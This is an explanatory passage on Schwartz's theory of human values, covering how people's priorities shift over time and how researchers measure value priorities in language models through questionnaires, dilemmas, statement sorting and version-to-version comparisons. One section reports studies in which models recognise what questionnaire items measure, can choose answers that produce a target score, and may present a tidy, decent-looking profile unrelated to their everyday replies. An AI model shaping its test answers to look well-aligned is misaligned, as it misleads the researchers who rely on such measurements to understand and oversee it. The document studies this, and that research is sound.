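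The averages also changed most among the millennials. For a woman of average age in that generation without higher education, the researchers' model implies that over twelve years stimulation fell by about 0.55 points and power by 0.43, while security rose by 0.36 and self-direction and universalism by about 0.2 each. These changes only partly fit the circle. Security rose as stimulation fell, and universalism rose as power fell, but self-direction and stimulation moved in opposite directions even though they are neighbours. The researchers measured stimulation and power with one item each, "an exciting life" and "social recognition", so those results depend heavily on how people understood the two phrases.

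Hedonism, achievement and conformity did not change in any generation, but hedonism was much more important to the millennials than to the oldest generation. Earlier surveys found that older people care less about pleasure, and Schwartz suggested that this was partly because the senses grow less sharp with age. The Dutch results suggest that much of the difference was there because the generations started with different priorities. Comparing old and young people at one time cannot separate these explanations.

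Two German panels cover longer periods. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used one of them, a panel of mostly highly educated peace activists and sympathisers. The main analysis included 242 people, whose average age was 28 in 1999 and 46 at the last survey in 2016–17. The researchers measured the four broader groups of values on a scale from 0 to 8. Conservation rose from 4.67 to 5.16 and self-transcendence from 6.19 to 6.41, while self-enhancement fell by 0.20. Openness to change fell from 4.76 to 4.58 over ten years and then returned to 4.76.

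The researchers did not centre these ratings, so changes in them do not directly show changes in priorities. The average rating across the four value groups rose by about 0.13. Relative to that average, self-transcendence gained only 0.09, conservation gained 0.36, and openness to change lost 0.13, even though its rating ended where it began.

Smallenbroek and colleagues attribute a little over 40% of the variation in the activists' scores to change within individuals, but this figure includes measurement error and temporary ups and downs. Differences in people's long-term trends account for only 3% to 6% of the variation. The activists chose to stay in the study for decades, so they may not resemble other Germans.

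To check this, the researchers used a representative German panel study that had collected data on people's life goals since 1990. Self-transcendence and conservation again rose with age and self-enhancement fell, but openness to change declined overall instead of recovering. The conservation score in this panel came from only two items, having a happy partnership and having children, so it could easily rise as people start families, even if they don't become more attached to social order or custom.

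### People keep the values they hold most strongly

Using a single correlation for each value means assuming that its importance is as stable for people who care a lot about it as for people who care little. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* with 2,875 Australians, who made best-worst choices among twenty narrower values in 2017 and again in 2019. They used quantile correlations, which estimate how closely two sets of scores match around a chosen point in the distribution, such as the 20th or 80th percentile.

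Over two years, values were on average more stable in people who considered them more important. The ordinary correlation for the desire for wealth and resources, a part of power, was 0.57, but it was 0.25 at the 20th percentile of importance and 0.92 at the 80th. Between the same percentiles, the correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.90 for tradition and from 0.33 to 0.90 for achievement. Across all twenty values, the ordinary correlations averaged 0.55. Those at the 80th percentile averaged 0.77, about the same as for personality traits such as sociability, which were no more stable in people who had them strongly.

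The main exceptions were benevolence and security, the values that mattered most to the sample as a whole. Lake and colleagues suggest that social norms support these values in nearly everyone, so their stability depends less on how much each person cares about them. They propose that people who care strongly about one of the other values act on it often, which strengthens it further.

The scoring may explain part of the result. Lake and colleagues used a ratio of "most important" to "least important" choices, which runs from 0.25 to 4, so the range for favoured values is much wider than the range for the others. However, they found a similar gradient in additional checks that included a rating scale. They also compared people who care more about a value with people who care less about it, which does not directly test whether a person's top three values are more stable than their bottom three.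 Hollen's students changed the middle of their lists more than either end.

If the values people care about most are usually the steadiest, a correlation that counts every place in the ranking equally could overstate how much someone has changed. A person whose least important values change places from year to year may keep making much the same choices.

### Changing priorities on purpose

Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 experiments, published between 1998 and 2019, that tried to change how important Schwartz's values were to people. Most participants were university students. The experimenters reported a change in nearly all the experiments, and where they gave its size, it was usually small to medium.

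In one study, Gregory Maio and his co-authors showed 175 British students a made-up ranking of values, supposedly by their peers, that put one group of values first. The students compared it with their own ranking, read a short essay in favour of those values and wrote about why their peers might hold them. The target values became more important to the students, and the opposing values became less important. This supports the idea that the circle constrains change, since the researchers had tried to change only the target values.

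Other experiments were less direct. German schoolgirls who watched scenes from the film *Into the Wild* came to care more about stimulation, self-direction and universalism, and less about conservation. In another experiment, four people spent 180 days in a sealed space simulator and came to value power less and benevolence more. Russo and colleagues note that this experiment had by far the largest effects and take it as a sign that adaptation works best for changing values. But with four people and no comparison group, one person's unusual answers could have produced much of the change.

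Only two of the 25 experiments tested whether the effect lasted weeks or months after the task. In an Israeli study, students spent half an hour reading evidence that people are kinder than most of us think, recalling their own helpful acts and writing an essay in favour of helping others. A comparison group did similar tasks about personality. In the first experiment, with 36 students, self-transcendence rose by about half a standard deviation (0.53). In a later one, with 58 students, an effect of 0.43 remained after four weeks. In a Japanese study, participants imagined how they would feel if they achieved each value, and their ratings rose straight afterwards. Three months later, the increase remained for only three specific values: protecting the environment, social justice and social order.

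Russo and colleagues conclude that people's priorities can be changed deliberately, but that the evidence mainly concerns temporary changes. They also warn that researchers may not have published failed experiments. Participants who have just written an essay praising kindness may guess what answer the researcher hopes for, although this would explain the four-week result less easily than the immediate one.

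### Telling a passing shift from a lasting change

Bardi and Goodwin count a temporary change as a real one because the value does matter more to the person when they answer. They also suggest that a person's value system may vary around an average, more in some people than in others. For example, bilingual people in Hong Kong who answered in English gave more weight to individualistic values than those who answered in Chinese. It would be odd to say that people acquire new values by switching languages and lose them by switching back. On this view, a change is lasting when the person's average itself moves.

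How important people say a value is can also depend on the issue they are considering. In one of the reviewed experiments, participants read about a conflict between protecting the environment and making money, and rated both values under different conditions, such as how soon the damage or the profit would come. Their ratings varied with the conditions, except among people who considered the two values equally important. A person may weigh a value differently in each case and still give the same answer when asked what matters in life generally.

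Two surveys cannot separate a passing shift from a lasting change, because the second may fall on an unusual day. Someone who answers it while anxious might rate security and conformity higher and stimulation lower, which would look like an orderly change around the circle. Bardi and colleagues acknowledge that the changes they found could be fleeting for this reason. A third survey helps distinguish the two. The woman's centred score for security rose from +0.50 to +0.95 after the burglaries. Rokeach required a value system to be enduring, so he would have reason to say that hers had changed if the score stayed near +0.95 in several later surveys, but not if it fell back to about +0.50 a year later.

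The woman's rise of 0.45 is also not unusually large. A typical score for security among the 811 pupils moved by 0.47 up or down in nine months, although the average fell by only 0.04.

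## What value surveys measure in language models

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models and will usually fill in a values questionnaire if given one. Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg gave GPT-3 the Human Values Scale in 2022, and many researchers have since scored models' answers the way psychologists score people's.

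A model is easier to survey repeatedly than a person. When the woman fills in a questionnaire a year after the burglaries, a new score may reflect noise or a change in her. A model stays the same until its developer alters it, and nothing carries over from one session to the next unless someone includes the earlier text. A researcher can therefore survey an identical respondent hundreds of times, and any differences between its answers must come from chance or from the way the researcher asked.

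### How researchers give a questionnaire to a model

The wording of the instruction affects what the answers mean. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) asked large language models (LLMs) how much the person in each portrait was like them and told them not to explain. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare each portrait with their "own underlying operating principles and alignment directives", and did not allow the reply that an AI has no feelings. Under that wording, any chatbot whose developer trained it to be polite should give a high rating to a portrait of someone polite, so the score partly measures the developer's rules.

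The order of the answer options can affect a model's responses. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, asked every question twice, once with the scale running from high to low and once from low to high, and averaged the results.

The instruction can also include a persona, such as a 40-year-old nurse who enjoys gardening. Without one, the model answers in its default character, which for a chatbot is usually a helpful assistant.

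Researchers can present all the items in one session or each item in a new one. In a single session, the model predicts its later answers from text that includes its earlier ones, so it can keep its answers consistent. Rozen and colleagues used one session because they wanted to know whether the answers could have come from a single person. For the Llama models in their study, giving the items one at a time did not significantly change the results.

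Finally, researchers choose the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than the most likely next word. At 0 it nearly always picks the most likely one, so repeated runs are almost identical, while at 0.7 they vary. Zhang and colleagues asked each question once at temperature 0. Rozen and colleagues ran each version of their questionnaire 300 times at 0 and 300 times at 0.7. Both teams centred the scores.

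### Four chatbots and 53,472 people

Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues made an early comparison of language models with human data in *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Values for Mental Health Integration* (2024). They gave Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Schwartz's revised 57-item questionnaire ten times each and compared the answers with those of 53,472 people. All four chatbots gave more weight to universalism and self-direction than people did, and less to achievement, power and security.

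Those chatbots are now out of date, and later work has made such comparisons harder to interpret. Rozen and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same questionnaire and used the same 53,472 people as their benchmark. When told only to rate the portraits, GPT-4 ranked obedience to rules first among the nineteen narrower values and care for close people 18th, whereas the people ranked them 16th and first. When told to answer as a person with a particular value, GPT-4 ranked benevolence first or third, depending on the temperature. GPT-4's value profile therefore depends on the instruction, and two studies of the same model can disagree because they prompted it differently.

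### When models reproduce the circle

Rozen and colleagues also tested whether models' answers form the circle of values. Among people, the circle comes from correlations across respondents, so they treated each run of the questionnaire as one respondent. They correlated the nineteen values across the 300 runs, drew a map, and rotated and shifted it to match the human map as closely as possible. The table gives the sum of the squared distances that remained between the two maps for runs at temperature 0, so smaller numbers mean a closer match.

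| Model | Bare instruction | One value named | Age, gender, job and hobby | Persona written by the model | Surname and title |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
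| Gemma 2 27B | no result | 0.16 | no result | 0.31 | 0.23 |

The bare instruction gave the worst match in every model with an available figure. Its 300 runs differed very little, so there was hardly any variation to correlate, and in Gemma 2 27B some values did not vary at all. The best match came from what Rozen and colleagues call a value anchor, an instruction to answer as a person with one stated concern, such as protecting the natural environment or obeying all rules and laws.

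The anchor named only one value, but it affected the scores for all nineteen. The anchored value scored highest, and the other scores fell with distance from it on the circle. The scores followed a wave around the circle in every model except Gemma 2 9B.

A wave of this kind is enough to produce a circle. Suppose that each value has an angle *θ* on the circle and that a run anchored at angle *α* gives it a score proportional to cos(*θ* − *α*). If the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation across runs between two values at angles *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ is

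cos(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂).

The correlation between two values is 1 if they are in the same place, 0 if they are a quarter turn apart, and −1 if they are opposite, so the map of these correlations is a circle.

The result therefore depends on the researchers asking about each value in turn and on what the models had learned about people. A model told to be rule-abiding must also rate adventure and family, and its ratings are roughly those of a rule-abiding person. Rozen and colleagues take this as evidence of an implicit understanding of how human values fit together. In GPT-4, the personas the model wrote for itself gave almost as good a match as the anchors, so that model did not need anyone to name a value.

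Schwartz explains the circle of values in people by the difficulty of pursuing opposite goals at once. A model that imitates nineteen kinds of people can reproduce the circle just by having learned the pattern from human writing. The maps show that models can do this across the imitated people, but the bare instruction, which comes closest to asking about the model itself, produced little sign of a circle.

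### Questionnaire answers and ordinary replies

Song and colleagues tested whether a questionnaire profile predicts how a model responds to ordinary requests. They used eight open models, whose internal probabilities outsiders can calculate, and Value Portrait, a collection of 104 real queries from chatbot conversations and from advice columns and forums, each with five prepared replies. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how closely replies matched their own thinking and had filled in Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire. A reply counted as expressing benevolence if people's benevolence scores had a correlation of at least 0.30 with their ratings of that reply.

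The researchers calculated how likely each model was to produce each prepared reply, without asking it to write anything. For each value, they averaged the logarithms of these probabilities over the replies that expressed it. This gave a second ranking of the ten values to compare with the ranking from the questionnaires.

The 40-item and 21-item questionnaires agreed fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 across the eight models. The ranking from the replies correlated with the two questionnaires at only 0.31 and 0.28. Its correlation with the 40-item version ranged from −0.08 in one Qwen model to 0.72 in another. In all eight models, power mattered more and hedonism less in the replies than in the 40-item questionnaire. Most other values shifted in different directions from model to model, so no standard correction would fix the questionnaire scores.

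Song and colleagues checked whether the replies were simply a bad measure. In people, questionnaire profiles predicted which replies a person identified with, even for participants whose answers the researchers had not used to link replies to values. Long replies are less probable than short ones whatever they express, because each extra word lowers the probability, but the gap remained when the researchers corrected for length.

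The replies are still a noisy measure. In the 40-item questionnaire, the value an item belonged to explained 53% of the variation in the models' ratings, against 23% by chance. For the reply probabilities, it explained about 4%, no better than chance. But it also explained only 8% of the variation in people's ratings of the same replies, against 2% by chance. Much of the difference between 53% and 4% therefore probably comes from realistic replies expressing several things at once, and would remain even if models were more consistent. The method also scores prepared replies, and a model writing freely might express other values.

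The questionnaire and the replies differed more clearly when models were given personas. Song and colleagues instructed seven of the models to answer as someone old or young, left-wing or right-wing, and so on. They compared the resulting changes with real differences between such groups in the European Social Survey, using a measure that is 1 if two sets of changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.60 for the 40-item questionnaire and −0.03 for the replies to everyday queries. A model told to be 80 years old rated the questionnaire's portraits much as an old person would, but its probable replies did not shift the way old people's values do.

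### Whether models recognise the test

One explanation for the gap is that it is easy to tell which value a questionnaire item measures. An item about someone who "wants to be rich" obviously measures power, while a reply about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly film night doesn't obviously measure any value. Song and colleagues asked the models whether each item measured each value and scored them from 0 to 1. The average was about 0.7 for the two values questionnaires and 0.09 for the replies.

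They then rewrote the items to make the target less obvious. In a personality questionnaire, the share of variation that the target trait explained fell from 49% to 24%. In the 40-item values questionnaire, it fell only from 53% to 43%, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.078).

Assistant training, the further training on instructions and preferred answers that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot, seems to make models respond more to such cues. In four pairs of models, compared before and after this training, the share of variation explained by an item's target value rose from 42% to 61% on average. With the rewritten items, it stayed at about 45%. The training also changed the reply probabilities in broadly similar ways across the four pairs, but those changes did not match the changes in the questionnaire results.

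The models' training data may also include the questionnaires. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four popular questionnaires. They hid the most informative word in each item of Schwartz's 40-item version and asked the models to supply it. The models gave the right word 59% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 85% of the time. The models also matched items to the right value with an average score of 0.92 out of 1. Few could recite the items, however. On average, correcting a model's attempt took more single-character changes than the item has characters.

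Han and colleagues call this strong contamination, but their tests cannot distinguish memory from comprehension. A reader who had never seen the questionnaire could guess many hidden words from the rest of the sentence, and could easily see that wanting to tell others what to do belongs under power. Han and colleagues also found that models could choose the answer that produced a given target score, which is easy in this questionnaire because agreeing with a portrait always raises the score for its value. Neither ability proves that a model adjusts its answers in an ordinary survey, but these abilities do mean that a neat profile, with benevolence high and power low, could come from a model that has learned what a decent respondent would say.

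Models are less reliable at identifying values in everyday text. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, gave 20 models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values, and asked which value each text most clearly expressed. The models' first answer was right 68.3% of the time, and the right value was among their first three answers 89.2% of the time. These figures may overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers kept only texts that two other models had labelled identically. The task was hard for people too, as two annotators chose the same value for only 62% of the texts.

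About half of the models' mistakes (50.9%) were confusions between neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle, twice the rate expected from each model's general habits. Some of these confusions were mostly in one direction. Models mistook universalism for benevolence in 29.5% of the universalism texts, for instance by reading a demand for equal treatment as a story about kindness, but mistook benevolence for universalism in only 2.9% of the benevolence texts. Such errors can affect any study in which one model scores the values in another's writing, as in the next experiment.

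### The same models in a questionnaire and in dilemmas

Zhang and colleagues gave the 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire and a set of dilemmas to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

For the dilemmas, the researchers took twelve pairs of opposing values from the circle, such as power and universalism, and wrote three scenarios for each pair, one public, one professional and one personal. In one, a country plans a dam that will make it dominant in its region but damage its downstream neighbours' ecosystems. In another, an athlete about to break a record sees a rival collapse. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, turned each of the 36 scenarios into five detailed stories.

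In the neutral version, which made up 180 of the 1,440 dilemma questions, the model read a story and said what the people in it should do and why. The other questions asked the model to take one side's role, forced a choice under pressure, or invited praise or criticism of a value.

GPT-4o also scored the replies, rating from 1 to 6 how much the writer resembled someone for whom each value at stake was a guiding principle. It rated the questionnaire answers in the same way. Its ratings of 150 replies correlated at 0.75 with those of three human annotators, whose ratings correlated with each other at 0.76. The researchers centred the scores twice, first on each model's average and then on the average of its ten values, so the results show only relative importance.

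The table gives the average shifts that Zhang and colleagues report and how many of the ten models moved in the same direction as the average. The pressure version stated that delay would cause total failure, ruled out compromise and required the model to choose between two options.

| Value | From questionnaire to neutral dilemmas | From neutral dilemmas to pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | +0.65 (8) | – |
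| Stimulation | – | −0.32 (9) |
| Hedonism | – | −0.47 (10) |
| Achievement | – | +0.39 (9) |
| Power | −0.38 (9) | – |
| Security | – | +0.58 (10) |
| Conformity | −0.99 (9) | +0.33 (8) |
| Tradition | +0.78 (10) | −0.54 (9) |
| Benevolence | +0.64 (10) | – |
| Universalism | −0.53 (8) | – |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models express broad ideals in a questionnaire but practical priorities in a concrete conflict, where they give more weight to personal choice, established custom and the welfare of people close by. In the first comparison, the models showed no common direction on achievement or security, with five moving in each direction.

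The shifts are large for centred scores, and most of them are consistent across the models, so they are unlikely to be noise. But they differ from the changes psychologists find in people, whose neighbouring values tend to rise and fall together. Tradition and conformity share a wedge of the circle, yet one rose by 0.78 and the other fell by 0.99. Benevolence and universalism also moved apart. The choice of opposing values in the dilemmas cannot explain this, because tradition and conformity faced the same three, and benevolence and universalism faced the same two.

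The content of the questions may explain the shift better. The conformity portraits describe someone who follows rules and is always polite, which fits a chatbot's "operating principles" very well. In the dilemmas, conformity conflicts with independence, novelty and pleasure, and a chatbot that follows its own rules need not advise other people to do what is expected of them. The reverse applies to tradition. Two of its four portraits describe religious devotion and acceptance of one's lot, which have little to do with an assistant's guidelines, while a dilemma about custom may involve a family or community that draws a sympathetic answer from the model. If so, much of the shift comes from comparing how the model describes itself with what it advises others to do, under the name of one value.

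Instructions changed the models' value scores even more. Zhang and colleagues had each model argue for one side of a conflict and then for the other. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the value's score was highest when the model argued for it, lowest when it argued against it, and in between when it took no side. They also instructed GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as a person governed by a single supreme principle. Whichever of the ten values they named as that principle ranked first, including hedonism, which GPT-5.2 otherwise ranked last.

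With no such instruction, these two models ranked the values similarly on neutral dilemmas. GPT-5.2 put security first, then universalism, benevolence and self-direction. Qwen3-Max put universalism first, then benevolence, security and self-direction. The rank correlation between their full rankings is 0.87. Both models also order the values roughly as people do on questionnaires, with each ranking correlating at 0.78 with the common ranking from Schwartz and Bardi's 13 national samples.

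### Which ranking is the model's value system

If a ranking of values defined a value system, each of the ten models would have had one value system when answering the questionnaire, another when answering the dilemmas and a third under pressure, even though the model itself had not changed.

One reason to choose the dilemma ranking is that Schwartz holds that values guide action mainly when they conflict, and a model can rate the portraits without giving anything up. But the pressure questions contain stricter conflicts than the neutral dilemmas, and they produced a different ranking. If conflict reveals the true order of a model's values, we still have to say which kind of conflict reveals it.

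One advantage of ranking a model's values by questionnaire is that psychologists measure people's value systems the same way. They use questionnaires because people's answers are somewhat related to their behavior, as in Schwartz's experiment on cooperation. Song and colleagues found only a weak relation between models' answers and their behavior, and without such a relation, there is little reason beyond habit to use the questionnaire on models.

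We could also count only the priorities that hold in every setting as a model's values, since Schwartz defines values as applying across situations. This would be faithful to the theory but might leave very little, because a few instructions changed the order of priorities completely. That change doesn't show that a model has no values, just as an actress can play a miser and still have values of her own.

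I think Zhang and colleagues' account suggests the best answer. They describe a model as holding many possible priorities at once, one of which appears when someone supplies a context. They compare this to measurement in quantum physics, but the comparison adds little, because ordinary dependence on context is enough to explain why different priorities appear.

On this view, a model's value system is the whole pattern of which priorities it shows in which settings. Differences in its priorities between two settings are part of that pattern, and the system changes only if its priorities change within the same setting.

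People's priorities also vary with their circumstances, as with the bilingual people in Hong Kong whose priorities depended on the language of the questionnaire. Bardi and Goodwin could still speak of a person's average, because each person lives one life with its own mix of situations. A model takes part in many separate conversations, and its users determine the mix of situations. Its average over dilemmas about dams and athletes therefore depends on which dilemmas the researchers happened to write.

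### Sorting 140 statements

Another way to reveal priorities is to limit how many things a respondent can call important. In Q methodology, which the psychologist William Stephenson introduced in 1935, respondents sort statements into columns from most to least important, and each column holds a fixed number. For *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) wrote 140 moral statements covering Schwartz's nineteen narrower values and had 35 people and 12 models sort them. The nine columns ran from +4 to −4 and held 8, 12, 16, 20, 28, 20, 16, 12 and 8 statements.

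The people sorted the statements on a screen. The models ranked all 140, and a program divided each ranking into columns of the required sizes. Because every sort has the same spread, the method would miss a change like the woman's, in which the distances between her values halved.

Each model sorted the statements ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at 0.7. The average correlation between the columns in repeated sorts ranged from 0.47 for GPT-5.1 at temperature 0 to 1.00 for two Qwen models at both temperatures. High repeatability does not necessarily indicate firm priorities, because a model that copied the order in which it received the statements would also score 1.00.

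Rewording the prompt changed GPT-5.1's rankings more than variation between runs would explain. Zheng and colleagues paraphrased the prompt and ran each wording three times. The average rankings from different wordings correlated at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. If single runs with the same wording correlate at 0.48, the averages of two sets of three runs should correlate at about 3 × 0.48 / (1 + 2 × 0.48) ≈ 0.73 when the wording has no effect.

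The models' priorities also differed from people's. The researchers found three typical viewpoints among the 35 people, which they named empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. They compared each model's average sort with the viewpoint it resembled most, and the median correlation was 0.14. That is much lower than the correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 that Rozen and colleagues found between anchored models and people. But ranking 140 mostly worthy principles requires finer distinctions than ranking benevolence above power, and 35 people are a small sample of human opinion.

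### Whether models share Schwartz's list

All these studies except the dilemmas and the realistic replies score models on goals that psychologists chose for people, and even those two sort the results into Schwartz's ten values. The argument that priorities define a value system begins with the premise that everyone holds the same basic values. Schwartz bases this premise on what human bodies and societies need. A language model has no body to please or keep safe, so his reasoning gives no reason to expect hedonism or security in a model. If models have the ten values, they probably got them from human writing and from their developers' training.

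The Russian texts and the questionnaire items show that models recognise the ten values, but it is less clear whether they hold them. Zhang and colleagues asked models for the benefits of each value and then for its drawbacks, and GPT-4o rated the attitude of each reply from −2 (rejection) to +2 (strong defence). Replies about power and conformity averaged slightly below zero (−0.06 and −0.11) even when the question asked for benefits, while replies about universalism and self-direction still averaged +0.79 and +0.57 when it asked for drawbacks. Replies that went against the request are more informative, because criticising a value on request is no sign of opposing it. They suggest that the models are firmly attached to universalism and self-direction and, at most, lukewarm about power and conformity.

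Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, tried to find models' values without starting from Schwartz's list. They relied on an old idea in psychology, that any value important enough to matter will have left words for it in the language. They proceeded in five steps:

1. They collected a large body of text by language models and used a model to extract statements that expressed a value, such as a preference for creative over highly structured work.
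2. Another model named the values behind each statement, such as autonomy or well-being, and counted how often each occurred.
3. They removed near-duplicates and kept the more frequent term.
4. They measured these values in the free writing of 33 models, each under 21 different instructions, which gave 693 "respondents".
5. They used principal component analysis to group values that rose and fell together.

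The five resulting factors were social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Social responsibility roughly corresponds to Schwartz's universalism and benevolence, risk-taking to stimulation, rule-following to conformity, and self-competence to achievement. Rationality has no obvious counterpart among Schwartz's ten values. Ye and colleagues report that their system fits measurements of models better, predicts more accurately how safely a model will behave, and works better as a target for training models to match human preferences than Schwartz's values do. They also argue that measuring values in free text avoids the biases of self-report.

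These are practical advantages, and predicting safety would be a good reason to use the five factors even if the list were incomplete. But the 693 respondents were not independent models. The 21 instructions were value anchors like those of Rozen and colleagues, so much of the variation between respondents came from telling models to emphasise particular values. The factors may describe how models respond to such instructions more than how the models differ by default. The test of fit may also favour the new system because the test assumes separate factors, whereas Schwartz arranges values in a circle and has warned against searching his data for factors.

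The method is also unlikely to find a value that people lack. The models that named the values learned their vocabulary from human language, so they would give anything they found a human name such as logic or equity. The five factors are therefore better evidence of a different grouping of human values than of values unique to models. Schwartz could ask researchers in other countries to add values missing from his list, but nobody yet has an equivalent way to ask a model.

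## Comparing the priorities of successive model versions

Developers replace their models every few months, and each new version may weigh safety against freedom, or achievement against kindness, differently from the one before. To support the claim that a new version has different values, a researcher needs to find a difference in priorities larger than the difference between two surveys of the same version. The difference should also remain when the questions are asked in another form.

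### Security moves from fourth place to first

Suppose version A of a language model has the ratings invented for the woman before the burglaries. Benevolence comes first, followed by universalism, self-direction, security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, tradition and power. Version B's rating for security is 5.6 instead of 4.8, and its other nine ratings are the same. Security therefore moves from fourth place to first, and benevolence, universalism and self-direction each drop one place.

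| Value | Rank in version A | Rank in version B | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Universalism | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Self-direction | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Security | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| The other six | 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 12. When there are no ties, the rank correlation for *n* values is

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

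which here gives 1 − 72/990 ≈ 0.927. That looks like near identity. It is slightly higher than the median rank correlation of 0.91 that Schwartz and Bardi found between one national sample and the average of the others.

Version B reverses the order of only three of the 45 pairs formed by the ten values, ranking security above benevolence, universalism and self-direction. But self-direction is opposite security on the circle of values, so a user who asks whether to give up a safe job to work independently may well get different advice from the two versions.

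If tradition and power exchange the last two places in version A, the squared rank differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/990 ≈ 0.988. If power instead rises from tenth place to seventh, the sum is 12 again.

| Change from version A | Rank correlation | Reversed pairs | Reversed pairs from opposite ends of an axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security rises from fourth to first | 0.927 | 3 | 1 (security and self-direction) |
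| Power rises from tenth to seventh | 0.927 | 3 | 0 |
| Tradition and power exchange places | 0.988 | 1 | 0 |

The first two changes have the same coefficient and the same number of reversed pairs, so telling them apart requires knowing which pairs reversed. In one, the model has started to put safety before freedom. In the other, it still cares little about power, but slightly more than it does about pleasure, excitement and custom. The coefficient depends on how far the values moved, not on which ones moved. Once the reversed pairs are known, their positions on the circle indicate whether a reversal is likely to affect many decisions.

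The circle also helps us judge whether a change is plausible. Only security rose in version B, which would be unusual in a person. That is a reason to check the questions that measure security, and any new safety rules from the developer, before concluding that the model's priorities had shifted in general.

### How wide the gaps are

Two values can switch order after a very small change in their scores. Self-direction is 0.2 points ahead of security in version A and 0.6 points behind it in version B, a shift of 0.8 points. If security had risen only to 5.1, it would still have overtaken self-direction, but by 0.1 points, and another run of the questionnaire might have restored the old order.

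Centring does not affect this gap. Version B's average rating is 4.38, so its centred scores are +1.22 for security and +0.62 for self-direction, still 0.6 apart. The gap is therefore convenient to report alongside each reversed pair, whichever side a researcher takes in the dispute about centring.

### When a model rates nearly everything at the top

Rankings work badly when a model gives most values the same rating. Suppose an early version rates nine values 6 and power 5, while a later one rates nine values 6 and tradition 5. The two profiles are almost the same. Tied values are usually given the average of the places they occupy, so the nine tied values in each version all rank fifth. The correlation between the two rankings is then −1/9, or about −0.11, which wrongly suggests that the profiles are unrelated.

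Some programs break ties by listing tied values in questionnaire order. If tradition and power come last on the questionnaire, the program ranks tradition ninth and power tenth in the early version and reverses them in the later one. The correlation is then 0.988. Both figures come from the same answers, and neither describes them well. Of the 45 pairs, 28 are tied in both versions, 16 are tied in only one, and one, tradition and power, is reversed. A researcher can describe the change by reporting these three counts.

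Larger models seem to have this problem less often. *Value Portrait* (2025), which introduced the real queries and prepared replies that Song and colleagues later used, compared 44 models at temperature 0. Within a model family, the larger models distinguished more clearly between values, while the smaller ones had similar scores for all of them. A larger new version may therefore appear to have acquired priorities when the old version's scores were just too similar to show any.

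Forced trade-offs avoid many ties, because a respondent who cares about both values still has to favour one. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave trade-offs of this kind to twelve models, including successive Claude and GPT releases, in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. But if a model treats two values as equal, its choice between them may be random, so the test needs to be repeated several times.

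### Comparing a version with itself

Models often give different answers to the same question, so two surveys will rarely match exactly even if nothing has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, therefore uses a null test that compares two independent samples of answers from one unchanged model, much as a laboratory technician checks a scale by weighing one object twice before weighing anything else. The two samples should differ only by noise.

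He gives the example of a study in which a model's rate of harmful answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. With 1,000 answers from each version, that is an increase from 4 harmful answers to 9. If the answers are independent, the difference of 0.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 0.36 points, so chance could easily have produced it.

The same reasoning applies to the gap between security and self-direction. Suppose this gap varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a researcher surveys each version 50 times. The standard error of the difference between the versions' average gaps is 0.5 × √(2/50) = 0.1. In a null test comparing two sets of 50 runs of version A, the average gaps should therefore usually differ by less than 0.2. The change of 0.8 between versions A and B is far outside that range.

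The calculation also shows how large a change the survey could miss. With a standard error of 0.1, a true change must be about 0.28 for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If the measured change is 0.05, the data are compatible with true changes from about −0.15 to +0.25. The researcher can then conclude that any change is probably smaller than a quarter of a point, which is more informative than "no significant difference".

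A comparison of model versions has to vary the questionnaire's wording as well as repeat it, because repetition does not remove the noise that wording adds. At temperature 0, repeated runs barely differ, so a null test that only repeats the questions will show almost no variation, and even a trivial difference between versions will look significant. If GPT-5.1's successor sorted Zheng and colleagues' 140 moral statements and its average sort correlated with GPT-5.1's at 0.30, the two versions would differ no more than GPT-5.1's own sorts differed when the prompt was reworded.

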